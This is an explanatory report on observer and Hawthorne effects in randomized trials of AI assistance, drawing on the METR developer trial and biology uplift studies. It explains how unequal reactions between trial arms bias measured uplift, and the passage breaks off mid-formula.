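# Observer effects on human participants in trials of AI assistance

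## What a trial of AI assistance is and what its participants know

An observer effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing they are in a study. It is a concern in trials of AI assistance, where researchers give an AI system to some people but not others and compare how well or how fast the two groups work. All participants know the researchers are measuring them, and nearly all know whether they have the AI. Either piece of knowledge could change how hard they work, how they use the AI, or whether they stay to the end. The trial would then measure their reaction to the experiment along with the AI's help.

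### How a trial runs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure of one trial in unusual detail. The trial, which ran in the summer of 2025, tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, advertised around Boston at universities, on social media and at community events. Applicants had to be adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and they had to accept random assignment to work with or without a chatbot. The 153 people who joined gave written consent and did safety training. They then all took a four-hour course in using chatbots, including those who would not be allowed to use one in the trial.

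An independent statistician then randomized the participants, which means that chance decided who got the AI and neither the researchers nor the participants had a say. The draw put 77 people in the AI group, or arm, and 76 in the no-AI arm. Randomization tends to spread talent, diligence and experience evenly across the arms, so a difference in outcomes that is too large to be luck must come from something that happened after the draw. Researchers usually attribute the difference to the AI, but it could also come from how people felt about the result of the draw.

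For eight weeks, the participants came to the laboratory for four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. People in the AI arm could use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the ordinary internet. People in the no-AI arm had only the internet, which they used on study laptops with firewalls that blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. This was to prevent contamination, which is the use of AI by people in the no-AI arm. Staff then scored each sample against fixed criteria, such as the share of cells still alive.

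Some trials randomize tasks instead of people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a coding trial of this kind by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked 16 software developers to list real work they wanted to do on their own projects. For nearly all of the 246 tasks in the study, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. An "arm" in this design is a set of tasks, and every developer works in both arms. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but it means that each developer switches back and forth between working with AI and working without it.

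Some studies have looser designs. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), one group of ten people alternated between AI and no AI from task to task. Alternating by rule protects less against unbalanced comparisons than assigning conditions at random. A second group of 47 people with programming experience typically did one task each, with or without AI.

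### Uplift, and how researchers calculate it

In this report, uplift is the change, positive or negative, in human performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. People use the word in several other ways. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help that AI gives to bad actors, and OpenAI for the improvement of one model version over another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites both usages in a survey of the terminology, but avoids the word itself because it presupposes that AI makes people better.

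When the outcome is success or failure, the usual summary is the risk ratio: the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the no-AI arm. (The name comes from medicine, where the event that researchers count is often an illness or a death.) Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 without. The risk ratio is 1.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. When the outcome is time, a percentage change is more natural. Becker and colleagues define theirs as

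S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that −50% means the work took half as long with AI.

Both measures are fractions whose denominator comes from the no-AI arm. If the people without AI in the invented example had tried harder than usual, and 25 of them had succeeded instead of 20, the risk ratio would have dropped from 1.5 to 1.2 with no change in what the AI could do.

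Researchers must also decide whom to count, because some participants quit, ignore the AI they have, or use AI when they should not. Researchers usually analyze by assigned group (or "intention to treat"), counting each person in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, whatever they did afterwards. In the biology trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis as non-completers. Dropping them would have been risky because if frustrated people leave one arm more often than the other, the people who remain are no longer comparable. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting medical trials, uses the corresponding term "treatment policy" strategy, which means using a participant's outcome regardless of whether they stopped or switched treatment.

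Analysis by assigned group estimates the effect of being in the AI arm, which includes both having the software and knowing that you have it. People in the other arm likewise know that they do not have it. The method deals well with participants who quit or break the rules, but it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of participants' reactions to their assignment.

### Estimating a benefit and estimating a danger

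Researchers run these trials for two purposes. A productivity trial, such as METR's coding trial, estimates a benefit, for instance how much faster programmers finish their work or how much better office workers write. A misuse-risk trial estimates how much AI helps someone do harm, most often with biological weapons, and both biology studies above are relevant to that question. Misuse-risk results can affect what companies do with a model. Anthropic ran misuse-risk trials on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift Anthropic found contributed to the model's stricter safety designation.

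The purposes call for different participants. METR could recruit the people it wanted to study and have them do work they would have done anyway. A misuse-risk trial can't recruit bioterrorists, so it has to use stand-ins, such as students, whose motives differ from an attacker's. This makes observer effects harder to even define. A programmer's day in the trial can be compared with an ordinary working day, but a stand-in has no equivalent baseline because the unobserved behaviour of interest is the attacker's.

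It is hard to say how many trials of each kind exist, because some are never published. The best picture of the field comes from interviews with the people who run them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US research institute RAND, reports interviews held in July and August 2025 with 16 of the 53 experts approached. (An RCT is a randomized controlled trial.) All 16 had run, or were then running, at least one study of how access to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, affects human performance. Seven worked at independent research institutions and six at universities. Only one came from an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more. Most were based in the United States, and ten had worked on just one such study.

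The interviews covered 16 studies. Fifteen were randomized trials with at least two arms. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven aimed at least partly to estimate the risk of misuse. Nine were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

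That median is small. If a trial splits 110 people evenly into two arms and about half of each arm succeeds, the margin of error on the difference between the arms is roughly plus or minus 19 percentage points, so a ten-point observer effect could go undetected. Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who design trials, not people who take part in them. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what practitioners worry about, including the difficulty of blinding, but not of whether observer effects occur.

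### What a participant learns

METR published the instructions it gave its developers, so it is possible to see quite exactly what they knew.

The developers knew the trial's topic from the recruitment document, which said that METR wanted engineers to test how effective AI tools are for software work. To explain why the study mattered, the document said that METR hoped to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research itself, and that developers might like to find out whether AI really speeds them up. Before tasks were randomly assigned, each developer also recorded estimates of how long every task would take with AI and without it.

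They knew their arm, task by task, because the list came back to them sorted into an "AI bucket" and a "No AI bucket".

METR asked the developers to record their screens while they worked and told them that its staff might watch. The staff did watch, and when they saw a developer missing an easy trick in Cursor, the AI code editor that most of the developers used, they emailed that person a tip. The outline for the exit interview included a question about how time tracking and screen recording had affected the developers' work, which suggests that METR took the possibility of such effects seriously. In the biology studies, Hong and colleagues collected chat logs and search histories throughout the eight weeks, and Zhang and colleagues had participants run a timer and tracked every call to the AI models on their platform.

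The developers in METR's trial also knew they would be paid $150 an hour. METR decided against a bonus for each finished task because developers might have cut corners or split their work into smaller pieces. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the people doing written tasks were hourly staff whose scores had no consequences for them, and the researchers argue that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little financial reason to try hard, which is a problem if the trial is meant to represent someone who badly wants to succeed.

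Medical and social research normally requires informed consent, so researchers can't simply keep all this from participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines, including one on telling participants about the AI, the handling of their data and the logging of what they do. That guideline permits deception only with an ethics board's approval and a debriefing. Others favour screen recordings, activity logs and even the tracking of mouse and keyboard use, so that researchers can catch contamination and measure effort. Each of these guidelines is sensible alone, but when researchers follow them all, participants are closely watched and have been told so. The paper also warns about Hawthorne effects, meaning that people work differently because someone is watching them.

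### Why participants cannot be blinded and assessors can

Blinding means keeping participants, staff or assessors unaware of who is in which arm. Drug trials do it with a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the real one. For chatbots, as Zhang and colleagues put it, "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". Participants can tell which arm they are in, because those in the AI arm type questions and read replies, while those in the no-AI arm find the site blocked. Researchers can give the no-AI arm a screen with the same layout and the AI features switched off, which helps rule out a nicer interface as the explanation for the result, but participants will still know they aren't using a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues say blinding is difficult because talking to the AI is a central part of doing the task. The result therefore still includes expectancy effects, which are changes in performance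 caused by what people believe the AI can do.

Assessors, unlike participants, can be kept from knowing who used AI, because they need to see only the finished work. In the biology trial, each participant submitted samples under a secret code. Two couriers who knew which arm each participant was in collected the samples but did not score them, and the samples from both arms were mixed together before testing. Assessors saw only the codes on the tubes, so they could not tell who had used a chatbot.

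Blinding assessors works less well for writing. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer and more often took the form of step-by-step lists, so an alert grader might guess from the style whether the writer had AI. In METR's trial, blinding was impossible for the main outcome, the time spent on each task, because the developers reported it themselves and so were their own assessors.

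Even perfect blinding of assessors prevents bias only in the scoring. If someone in the no-AI arm became discouraged in the second week, or someone in the AI arm took extra care because a researcher might watch the recording, that reaction affected the work itself, and an accurate score will reflect it. Randomization does not help either, because these reactions begin after participants are assigned to arms. A trial can therefore use both safeguards and still leave open whether participants would have worked the same way had nobody been studying them.

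## Whether people work differently when watched

People commonly call this worry the Hawthorne effect, but they use the term for several things. Here it means only reactions to being watched or given attention by other people.

Evaluation apprehension, the fear of other people's judgement, is related to the Hawthorne effect but separate from it. A student can feel it while sitting an exam in an empty room if a teacher will mark the paper later. Answering questions can also change what people do. The developers in METR's study estimated how long each task would take before they started, and someone who has just written down "two hours" may plan the work differently. Finally, there is a novelty effect, because a new tool is interesting for a while. An office worker whose employer bought an AI system last week would feel it too, so it isn't really a reaction to the study. The four effects differ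 in what would remove them. Switching off the recorder would end the Hawthorne effect but not the fear of a bad grade, dropping the questionnaires would end the effect of answering them, and the novelty effect would fade with time.

Researchers often don't make these distinctions. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022), Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues describe their trial of posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms. Flu vaccination rose in both arms, while public health data showed a fall. They suspected a Hawthorne effect, but when they searched the literature, they found that the term was either undefined or unclearly defined.

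### What happened at the Hawthorne Works

The Hawthorne Works was a Western Electric factory near Chicago that made telephone equipment. In 1924 the company and the US National Research Council began an experiment there to find out whether better lighting makes workers more productive. The workers were women in three departments who mostly assembled relays (the switches in a telephone exchange) and wound coils of wire. Over the next three years, engineers varied the electric light and counted what the women produced. The original lamps gave 4 foot-candles, and the engineers went as high as 36. In the last phase they blacked out the windows of one room and lowered the light in steps to 1.4 foot-candles, where they kept it for one day.

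In the popular version of the story, output rose every time the lighting changed, even when it dimmed, because the women were responding to the attention. A second series of experiments, which ended in 1932, seemed to confirm this. The company varied rest breaks and working hours, and the women reportedly worked harder whatever the conditions. Elton Mayo, an academic consultant on these experiments, summarized them in an influential 1933 book. A methods textbook introduced the term "Hawthorne effect" twenty years later.

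Nobody had properly analysed the lighting data, though. The engineers never wrote up the experiments, the only account from the time was a few paragraphs in a trade journal, and scholars thought the records were gone. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), Levitt and List report finding them in two archives, in Milwaukee and Boston.

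Every lighting change took effect on a Monday, because the engineers rearranged the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output was very low on Saturdays, so comparing the last day before a change with the first day after it would have shown a jump nearly every time. Levitt and List found the same jump on Mondays when the lighting had not changed.

The longer trends offer little support for the popular story that workers produced more because they were being studied. In the first year, output did rise to about 10% above its starting level and then fall when the experiment paused for the summer. But in the second year the engineers changed the light in only one room, and output rose in the other two as well. It also fell in all three rooms the following summer, so the dips were probably seasonal. After adjusting for trends, weather, day of the week and the amount of light, Levitt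 and List estimated that output was 3–4% higher while an experiment was running. That difference disappeared when they added finer controls for room and month.

Levitt and List also devised a new test, comparing how output responded to electric light and to daylight. The women knew that the researchers controlled the lamps but not the weather, so if the women were reacting to the experiment, output should have responded more to electric light. It did, but a typical change in electric light moved output by less than 1%. They call this weak evidence for the effect, and they found little support for it in daily data from the second series.

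The original studies are therefore consistent with an effect of a few percent or with no effect. They do not support the idea that observation automatically makes people more productive, although many people remember them as showing this.

### Studies designed to detect the effect

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to detect or measure the effect, under any definition. Eight were randomized trials, and all but one of the 19 concerned health. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect, and five clearly found none.

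McCambridge and colleagues used odds ratios to pool the fourteen studies that had yes-or-no outcomes. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The overall ratio was 1.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.30. If half of people would do something when nobody is studying them, a ratio of 1.17 means that about 54% would do it in a study. The ratio was 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41) for the eight studies in which people were under observation or knew about the study, and 1.07 (1.00 to 1.15) for the six studies on the effect of answering questions.

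These averages are not very useful by themselves, because the results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and that researchers should stop using the term without defining it.

Results vary between individual studies. After researchers announced that they would be watching hand hygiene in intensive care units, clinicians used hand rub on 45% of the occasions that called for it, up from 29%. Ten paediatricians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 46% of viral cases when unobserved, and in 17% when researchers were recording the visit. Obstetricians, however, estimated babies' weight before birth no more accurately when they knew researchers were checking. About 68% of their estimates were close to the true weight either way. In a randomized trial with 465 academic peer reviewers, those who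 knew about the study did not write detectably better reviews than those who didn't.

Observation may affect what people can change simply by deciding to, such as how often a doctor cleans her hands, but not skills such as guessing a baby's weight accurately. This is a guess based on four studies, two of which compare different time periods rather than randomized groups. McCambridge and colleagues say only that the effect, if there is one, depends heavily on the task and the context.

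In a placebo-controlled trial of ginkgo for dementia, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007, *The Hawthorne Effect*) also randomized the amount of attention by varying how often a researcher visited each of the 176 participants at home. Half got full assessments at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half got a short assessment at the start and a full one at six months, with their pills arriving by post in between. The ginkgo had no detectable benefit, but at six months the frequently visited group scored 2.0 points better on a 70-point test of cognition (95% interval 0.1 to 3.9), which is about the benefit found in trials of a standard class of dementia drugs.

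Attention alone probably did not cause this difference. The frequently visited group had taken the test two more times, and although McCarney and colleagues changed the word lists between visits, they could not rule out a practice effect. They also thought it unlikely that being in a study had really improved anyone's cognition. The frequently visited group rated its quality of life slightly lower than the other group rated theirs, so more attention was not better on every measure. The result is still a warning for trials that test people repeatedly, because extra contact with researchers produced a difference as large as a drug's effect.

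### How quickly the reaction fades

The best evidence on timing comes from outpatient clinics in the Arusha region of Tanzania. In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) asked patients as they left what the doctor had done, so they could measure the quality of consultations that no researcher had seen. Quality was steady before the research team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, and then declined. It returned to about its original level between the 10th and 15th consultations, while the observer was still in the room.

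A second paper, *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008), describes the setting in more detail. The observers were doctors who sat silently and gave no feedback, and the team had told the doctors being observed that the research would not affect them in any way. Unobserved doctors at the same clinics did not change, so the jump wasn't due to something else that happened that day. The timing is less certain than the jump, because the team observed only 12 doctors in this part of the work, with an average of just 11 consultations after its arrival.

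Leonard and Masatu explain the pattern with a simple model in which the quality of a doctor's work is

q = λ(s) × θ

where θ is the best the doctor can do, s is how much scrutiny the doctor is under, and λ is the share of that best, between 0 and 1, that the doctor actually delivers. The share rises with scrutiny, but by less and less. Someone who is already working near their limit, because of a demanding boss or their own standards, therefore has little room to react to an observer. A larger data set, with 80 doctors and over 1,100 consultations, fits this. The average doctor carried out about half of the recommended questions and examinations, and about 10 percentage points more when the observers had just arrived. Doctors in government clinics, where supervisors had less power to act on what they found, reacted most.

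Most doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the observers were new, but doctors at one organisation ordered fewer. The research team was already worried that this organisation was running tests that patients' symptoms didn't call for. The doctors there seem to have moved towards what a colleague would approve of.

People who behave better when watched do not always get better results. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a trial in schools with two control groups, only one of which researchers observed. The researchers found strong Hawthorne effects in how teachers behaved, but pupils' test scores were identical in the two groups. A trial that scores finished work may therefore be less affected by observation than one that scores how people do the work.

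### Easy tasks, hard tasks and an audience

Asking patients routine questions is a very different task from debugging a program. Psychologists have long studied how other people's presence affects performance on tasks of different difficulty, under the name social facilitation. Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social Facilitation*, combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. With others present, people did simple tasks faster, but they did complex tasks more slowly and made more mistakes on them. The effects were small, typically accounting for between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.17.

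Robert Zajonc's classic explanation, from 1965, is that company arouses people, which makes them more likely to do whatever comes most naturally. That is usually right on an easy or well-practised task but often wrong on a hard one. Nickolas Cottrell and others objected that an audience matters because it can judge. The disagreement is relevant to AI trials because a researcher may judge a screen recording weeks later without ever having been in the room. Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2016) conclude in *Social Facilitation* that psychologists are no closer to isolating the process than they were a century ago. Zajonc had tested his theory on cockroaches. FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, an open textbook chapter, describes a replication in which the cockroaches were slower in company on both easy and hard tasks.

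Studies of physical tasks are the most relevant to laboratory work. A review of 82 of them by van Meurs, Greve and Strauss found that an audience generally improves performance on strength and endurance tasks, but that tasks requiring coordination under time and precision pressure do not follow the same pattern. *Social Facilitation and Motor Performance*, a thesis that combines 39 studies, reports a slight benefit from the mere presence of others and worse performance when others evaluate the person doing the task. Pipetting tiny volumes into the right wells requires precision, so a beginner would probably do it a little worse with a supervisor watching beside her.

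The most dramatic result about programmers comes from *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, a randomized trial from 2020. In it, 48 computer science students worked on a coding problem at a whiteboard, either alone or in front of an interviewer. According to SHRM, an association for human resources managers, about two-thirds of the students who worked alone solved it, against about one-third of those with an interviewer. But only the students with an interviewer had to explain their thinking aloud as they worked. That is hard in itself, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the interviewer's presence.

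A follow-up suggests that being recorded does less harm than being watched by an interviewer. In *Asynchronous Technical Interviews*, Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) had 24 students think aloud alone while recording their screens, and compared them with the 24 who had faced an interviewer in the earlier trial. The recorded students showed less stress and explained themselves more clearly, and their code was as good or in some respects better. But they also had an hour instead of 30 minutes, different problems, and a code editor instead of a whiteboard. Behroozi and colleagues also did not randomize students between the two settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

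### Software and cameras that monitor

Employers have monitored office workers electronically for decades, for example by counting keystrokes or recording calls. This monitoring resembles what happens in an AI trial more closely than a doctor sitting in the corner does. Researchers have pooled studies of it more than once, with slightly different results for performance.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found a small positive correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance across 26 samples (95% interval 0.03 to 0.19). If the groups are of equal size, this means the average monitored worker does better than about 59% of unmonitored ones. The correlation seemed to depend on the stated purpose of the monitoring. It was 0.20 when the purpose was administrative or related to safety, 0.08 when it was to appraise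 performance or prevent losses, and −0.05 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) when workers were given no reason. However, the group's final published version reports no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, also found almost no correlation with performance (−0.01 across 32 samples, interval −0.06 to 0.03), and the figure was the same for quantity and quality of work.

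In both analyses, monitoring makes people more stressed, though the correlations are small, at 0.19 in Ravid and colleagues and 0.11 in Siegel and colleagues. Performance hardly changes, possibly because some people work harder under monitoring and others get worse, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

The evidence on whether cameras change research participants' behaviour is weak. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, reviewed 28 studies. In the nine they could pool, 15% of participants said that the camera had changed their behaviour (95% interval 8% to 23%). Six studies reported that people grew more comfortable or reacted less the longer they were on camera. This evidence all came from surveys or participants' comments, and people may not know whether a camera has changed what they do. Herath and colleagues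 suggest that a camera changes behaviour much less often than a human observer does, but their figure for human observers comes from measured behaviour such as handwashing, while their figure for cameras comes from self-reports.

### What to expect from someone coding or pipetting under observation

The developers in METR's trial were experienced and worked on their own projects while software recorded their screens. They already cared about the work, so under Leonard and Masatu's model they probably had little unused effort for an observer to bring out. If they reacted at all, it was most likely in ways they could consciously control, such as staying off social media during a task. This would make them slightly faster on routine work, but self-consciousness could slow them down on a difficult bug.

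The monitoring studies give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the standard deviation of output between workers is 30% of the average, the range from the bottom of Siegel and colleagues' interval to Ravid and colleagues' 0.11 corresponds to anything from about 4% less output to about 7% more. An effect of that size would be negligible in a trial that found AI saved half the time, but not in one that found a saving of 5%.

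The effect of being watched is harder to predict for beginners in a laboratory. They may have more room than professionals to try harder, especially if they are there for the hourly pay, so an observer could make them follow the protocol more diligently. But nearly everything they do is difficult for them, so an observer could also make them clumsier at carrying it out. If the pooled odds ratio of 1.21 applied to them, a success rate of 20% would become about 23%. That ratio comes largely from tasks where people already knew what to do, however, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for beginners.

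Any reaction to being watched should be strongest at the start. The doctors in Tanzania were back to normal after 10 to 15 patients. In the eight-week biology trial run by Hong and colleagues, most of the work took place long after the first few sessions, by which time participants had probably stopped noticing any camera or logging program. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants in one group typically did a single task each, so they had little chance to get used to being observed. New attention from researchers could also restart the reaction. METR's staff emailed tips to developers after watching them work, and such an email reminds the recipient that someone is watching. In the review by McCambridge and colleagues, the only two studies with effects lasting beyond six months were those in which researchers had repeatedly questioned the same people.

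Much of this evidence applies poorly to trials of AI assistance. The large effects come from health workers who knew exactly what good behaviour looked like, such as washing their hands, and it is less obvious how programmers should change their work to make a good impression when their screens are recorded. Participants might instead act on their guesses about the result the researchers want, which psychologists call demand characteristics. The monitoring studies often involve call centres and simple laboratory tasks, where the observer is an employer who can punish or reward. People in AI trials also know about the recording when they volunteer, and those who would mind it most may never sign up.

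None of these studies involved people working with an AI system. Participants in the AI arm may know that researchers can read every question they type, including ones they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. They might ask fewer of these questions or phrase them more carefully, and so get more or less help. Researchers may log the search histories of people in the no-AI arm, but search terms usually reveal less about what someone doesn't understand than a long conversation does. If participants respond to this difference, observation affects the two arms differently.

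## Why an effect shared by both arms may still bias the result

Many researchers accept that people work differently when they know they are in a study, but deny that this matters for a randomized trial. Participants in both arms know they are in a trial, so any reaction should affect both arms equally and cancel out when the results are subtracted. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020), which reports a series of programming experiments, says that a Hawthorne effect might have occurred but would have affected both programming methods equally. McCarney and colleagues similarly wrote that extra attention in clinical trials may improve results in both arms but should not change the difference between them.

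The argument rests on three claims:

1. Researchers watch both arms in the same way.
2. People in both arms react in the same way.
3. The reaction changes the result by the same amount in both arms, on whatever scale the trial reports.

If all three are true, the reaction cancels. The claim about equal amounts is the easiest to overlook. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014, *In randomization we trust?*) call it the additivity assumption and consider it untenable in trials that try to change people's behaviour. Randomization does not guarantee that the treatment will help by the same amount once the study itself has changed how people behave.

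### The bias in symbols

Let Y(a, w) be a person's outcome, for example 1 if they complete a task and 0 if they fail. Here a is 1 if the person has AI and 0 if not, and w is 1 if the person knows that researchers are studying them ("watched", for short) and 0 if not. Each person has four possible outcomes, one for each combination of a and w, and a trial shows only one of them. E[ ] means the average over the population.

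Everyone in a trial is watched, so the trial estimates

E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

Usually, people want to know what AI does when no researcher is involved, which is

E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

The bias is the trial's quantity minus the one people want. Grouping the four terms by arm gives

Bias = E[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The bias in the estimated difference between the arms is the differential observer effect, which is the average effect of being watched on people who have AI minus the average effect on people who don't. A large observer effect does not bias this estimate if it is equally large in both arms, but a small one does if it occurs in only one.

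Epidemiologists have worked on the same problem. In *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024) use nearly the same notation for "trial engagement effects", which include Hawthorne effects, extra medical care, and regular contact with staff that keeps patients taking their pills. Most earlier work assumed that taking part in a trial has no such effects. *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data* (2024) also makes that assumption, but calls it strong and notes that it may rule out Hawthorne effects. Ung and colleagues allow the trial to change people's outcomes and assume only that the treatment makes the same difference inside the trial as outside it. This is equivalent to assuming that the bias above is zero, and they still call it a strong assumption.

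An ordinary trial cannot check this, because its data include neither of the terms with w = 0. McCarney and colleagues could check something close to it, because they randomized both the drug and the number of home visits. They found no interaction between the two, but the drug had no detectable benefit, so there was little for the extra visits to strengthen or weaken.

### Equal in what units?

Suppose that, if nobody were watching, 20% of people would succeed at a task without AI and 30% would succeed with it. The table shows what a trial would find under different reactions to being watched. All the numbers are invented.

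| What watching does | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.50 |
| Adds 10 points in both arms | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Multiplies success by 1.5 in both arms | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.50 |
| Adds 10 points in the no-AI arm only | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Adds 10 points in the AI arm only | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.00 |

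If being observed raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in both arms, the standard defence that a shared effect cancels out holds for the difference in success rates but not for the risk ratio. The AI still helps 10 more people in every 100 succeed, but the risk ratio understates this benefit. If being observed multiplies both success rates by the same number, the difference is biased instead of the ratio.

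Watching participants can leave both the ratio and the difference between the two arms' rates unchanged only if watching has no effect or the AI has no effect. To keep the ratio unchanged, watching has to multiply both rates by the same number. That also multiplies the difference by that number, so the difference stays the same only if the number is 1 or the difference was already zero. Ung and colleagues make a similar argument and conclude that researchers have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide on which scale, if any, they are willing to assume that the reaction to being watched cancels out.

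A percentage saving depends on the ratio of the times in the two arms, so an effect that takes the same number of minutes off both can change it. Say a programming task takes 60 minutes without AI and 48 with it, a saving of 20%. If screen recording keeps developers off social media, and this saves 10 minutes on every task, the times fall to 50 and 38 minutes and the saving appears to be 24%. If developers instead do everything 10% faster, the saving stays at 20%.

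The choice of scale matters less when the observer effect is modest. If being watched multiplied the odds of success in both arms of the invented example by 1.21, the pooled figure from the review by McCambridge and colleagues, success would rise to about 23% without AI and 34% with it. The difference would be 11 points instead of 10, and the risk ratio 1.47 instead of 1.5. A reaction in only one arm can bias the result much more, since ten extra points in the no-AI arm would be enough to hide the AI's entire benefit.

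### Unequal attention and unequal reactions

The two arms of an AI trial are not observed in quite the same way, because chat logs can reveal more than search histories. Smaller differences in procedure can also matter. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne give the example of a trial that asks only the treatment group for feedback on the treatment, which could make those people think harder about their own behaviour. An AI trial would do the same if it asked people in the AI arm to rate the chatbot after every session and asked the no-AI arm nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a researcher who is enthusiastic about AI may give the AI arm a richer introduction.

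Researchers can remove most of these differences by giving both arms the same forms, training and contact with staff. Hong and colleagues, for example, gave both arms the same chatbot course.

Getting both arms to react alike to observation is hard because participants know which arm they are in. Those with AI may think the researchers are testing the software, while those without it may think they are being tested themselves. The arms may also differ in how much unused effort people have, which in Leonard and Masatu's model determines how strongly they respond to an observer. If having AI tempts people to make less effort, for instance by accepting its first draft, the AI arm has more room to improve when observed.

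Participants assigned to work without AI can also react to the assignment itself, by competing with the AI arm or by giving up. This reaction is part of the observer effect in the no-AI arm, because nobody has denied them AI outside the trial. The AI arm has no equivalent reaction.

### Ceilings, floors and slower, better work

Even if researchers treat both arms identically and all participants respond with the same extra effort, the result can be biased, because that effort may improve performance more in one arm than in the other.

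The simplest reason is that scores have a maximum. Suppose people average 95% on a test with AI and 70% without it, and the extra effort they make when observed normally adds 10 points. The no-AI arm rises to 80%, but the AI arm can't exceed 100%, so the AI's apparent benefit shrinks from 25 points to at most 20. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists ceilings as a separate threat, giving the example of experts who already do the tasks almost perfectly and so have nothing to gain from AI. Observation makes the problem worse by pushing scores closer to the maximum.

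A floor has the opposite effect. If beginners without AI cannot complete a laboratory protocol however hard they try, extra effort leaves their success rate at 0%. The same effort might raise the rate for beginners with AI from 10% to 15%, and the trial would then overstate the benefit by half. The risk ratio would be undefined because its denominator is zero.

McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne also describe a ceiling on motivation. Some heavy drinkers are ready to cut down and need only a prompt. If the study's questionnaires prompt them in both arms, fewer people are left for the treatment to influence, and it looks weaker than it is. McCambridge and colleagues think the bias can also make a treatment look stronger than it is, when the behaviour is new to people and needs planning. In one study, a long questionnaire about sex made teenagers more receptive to a programme on condom use, so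 the programme's measured effect depended partly on the questionnaire.

Many tasks also have more than one outcome, and people who know someone is watching may trade one for another. Suppose a programmer needs 100 minutes for a task without AI and 70 with it, a saving of 30%. When someone is watching, she checks her work more carefully. This takes 5 extra minutes for code she wrote herself, but 15 for code the AI wrote, because it is new to her. The times become 105 and 85 minutes, and the saving falls to 19%. The trial therefore understates how much time AI saves an unwatched programmer, but the extra checking probably leaves fewer bugs in the AI-assisted code. If the trial counted bugs instead of minutes, the same behaviour could bias the result in the AI's favour.

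### When effort and AI help or replace each other

Economists call effort a complement to AI if trying harder is worth more with AI than without it, and a substitute if it is worth less. Effort can be a complement because a careful user checks a chatbot's answers and catches errors that a careless user would copy. It can also be a substitute, because a diligent person without AI might read the whole manual and find what the chatbot would have told her.

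Chassang, Padro i Miquel and Snowberg (2010), in *Selective Trials*, have a simple model of the first case. They imagine a trial of a water treatment product, in which a household's chance of staying healthy is

q + R × e × a

where q is the chance without the product, a is 1 for households that have it, e is the effort they put into using it (from 0 to 1), and R is how much it helps those who use it properly. The measured benefit depends on both R and effort, and the trial does not observe effort. If the product raises the share of healthy households by only 5 points, it may be a weak product that everyone uses or a stronger one that most people leave in the cupboard.

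In AI trials, effort also matters to people who don't have the AI, and the AI may help even people who make no effort. Two more terms allow for this:

Chance of success = q + b × e + c × a + R × e × a

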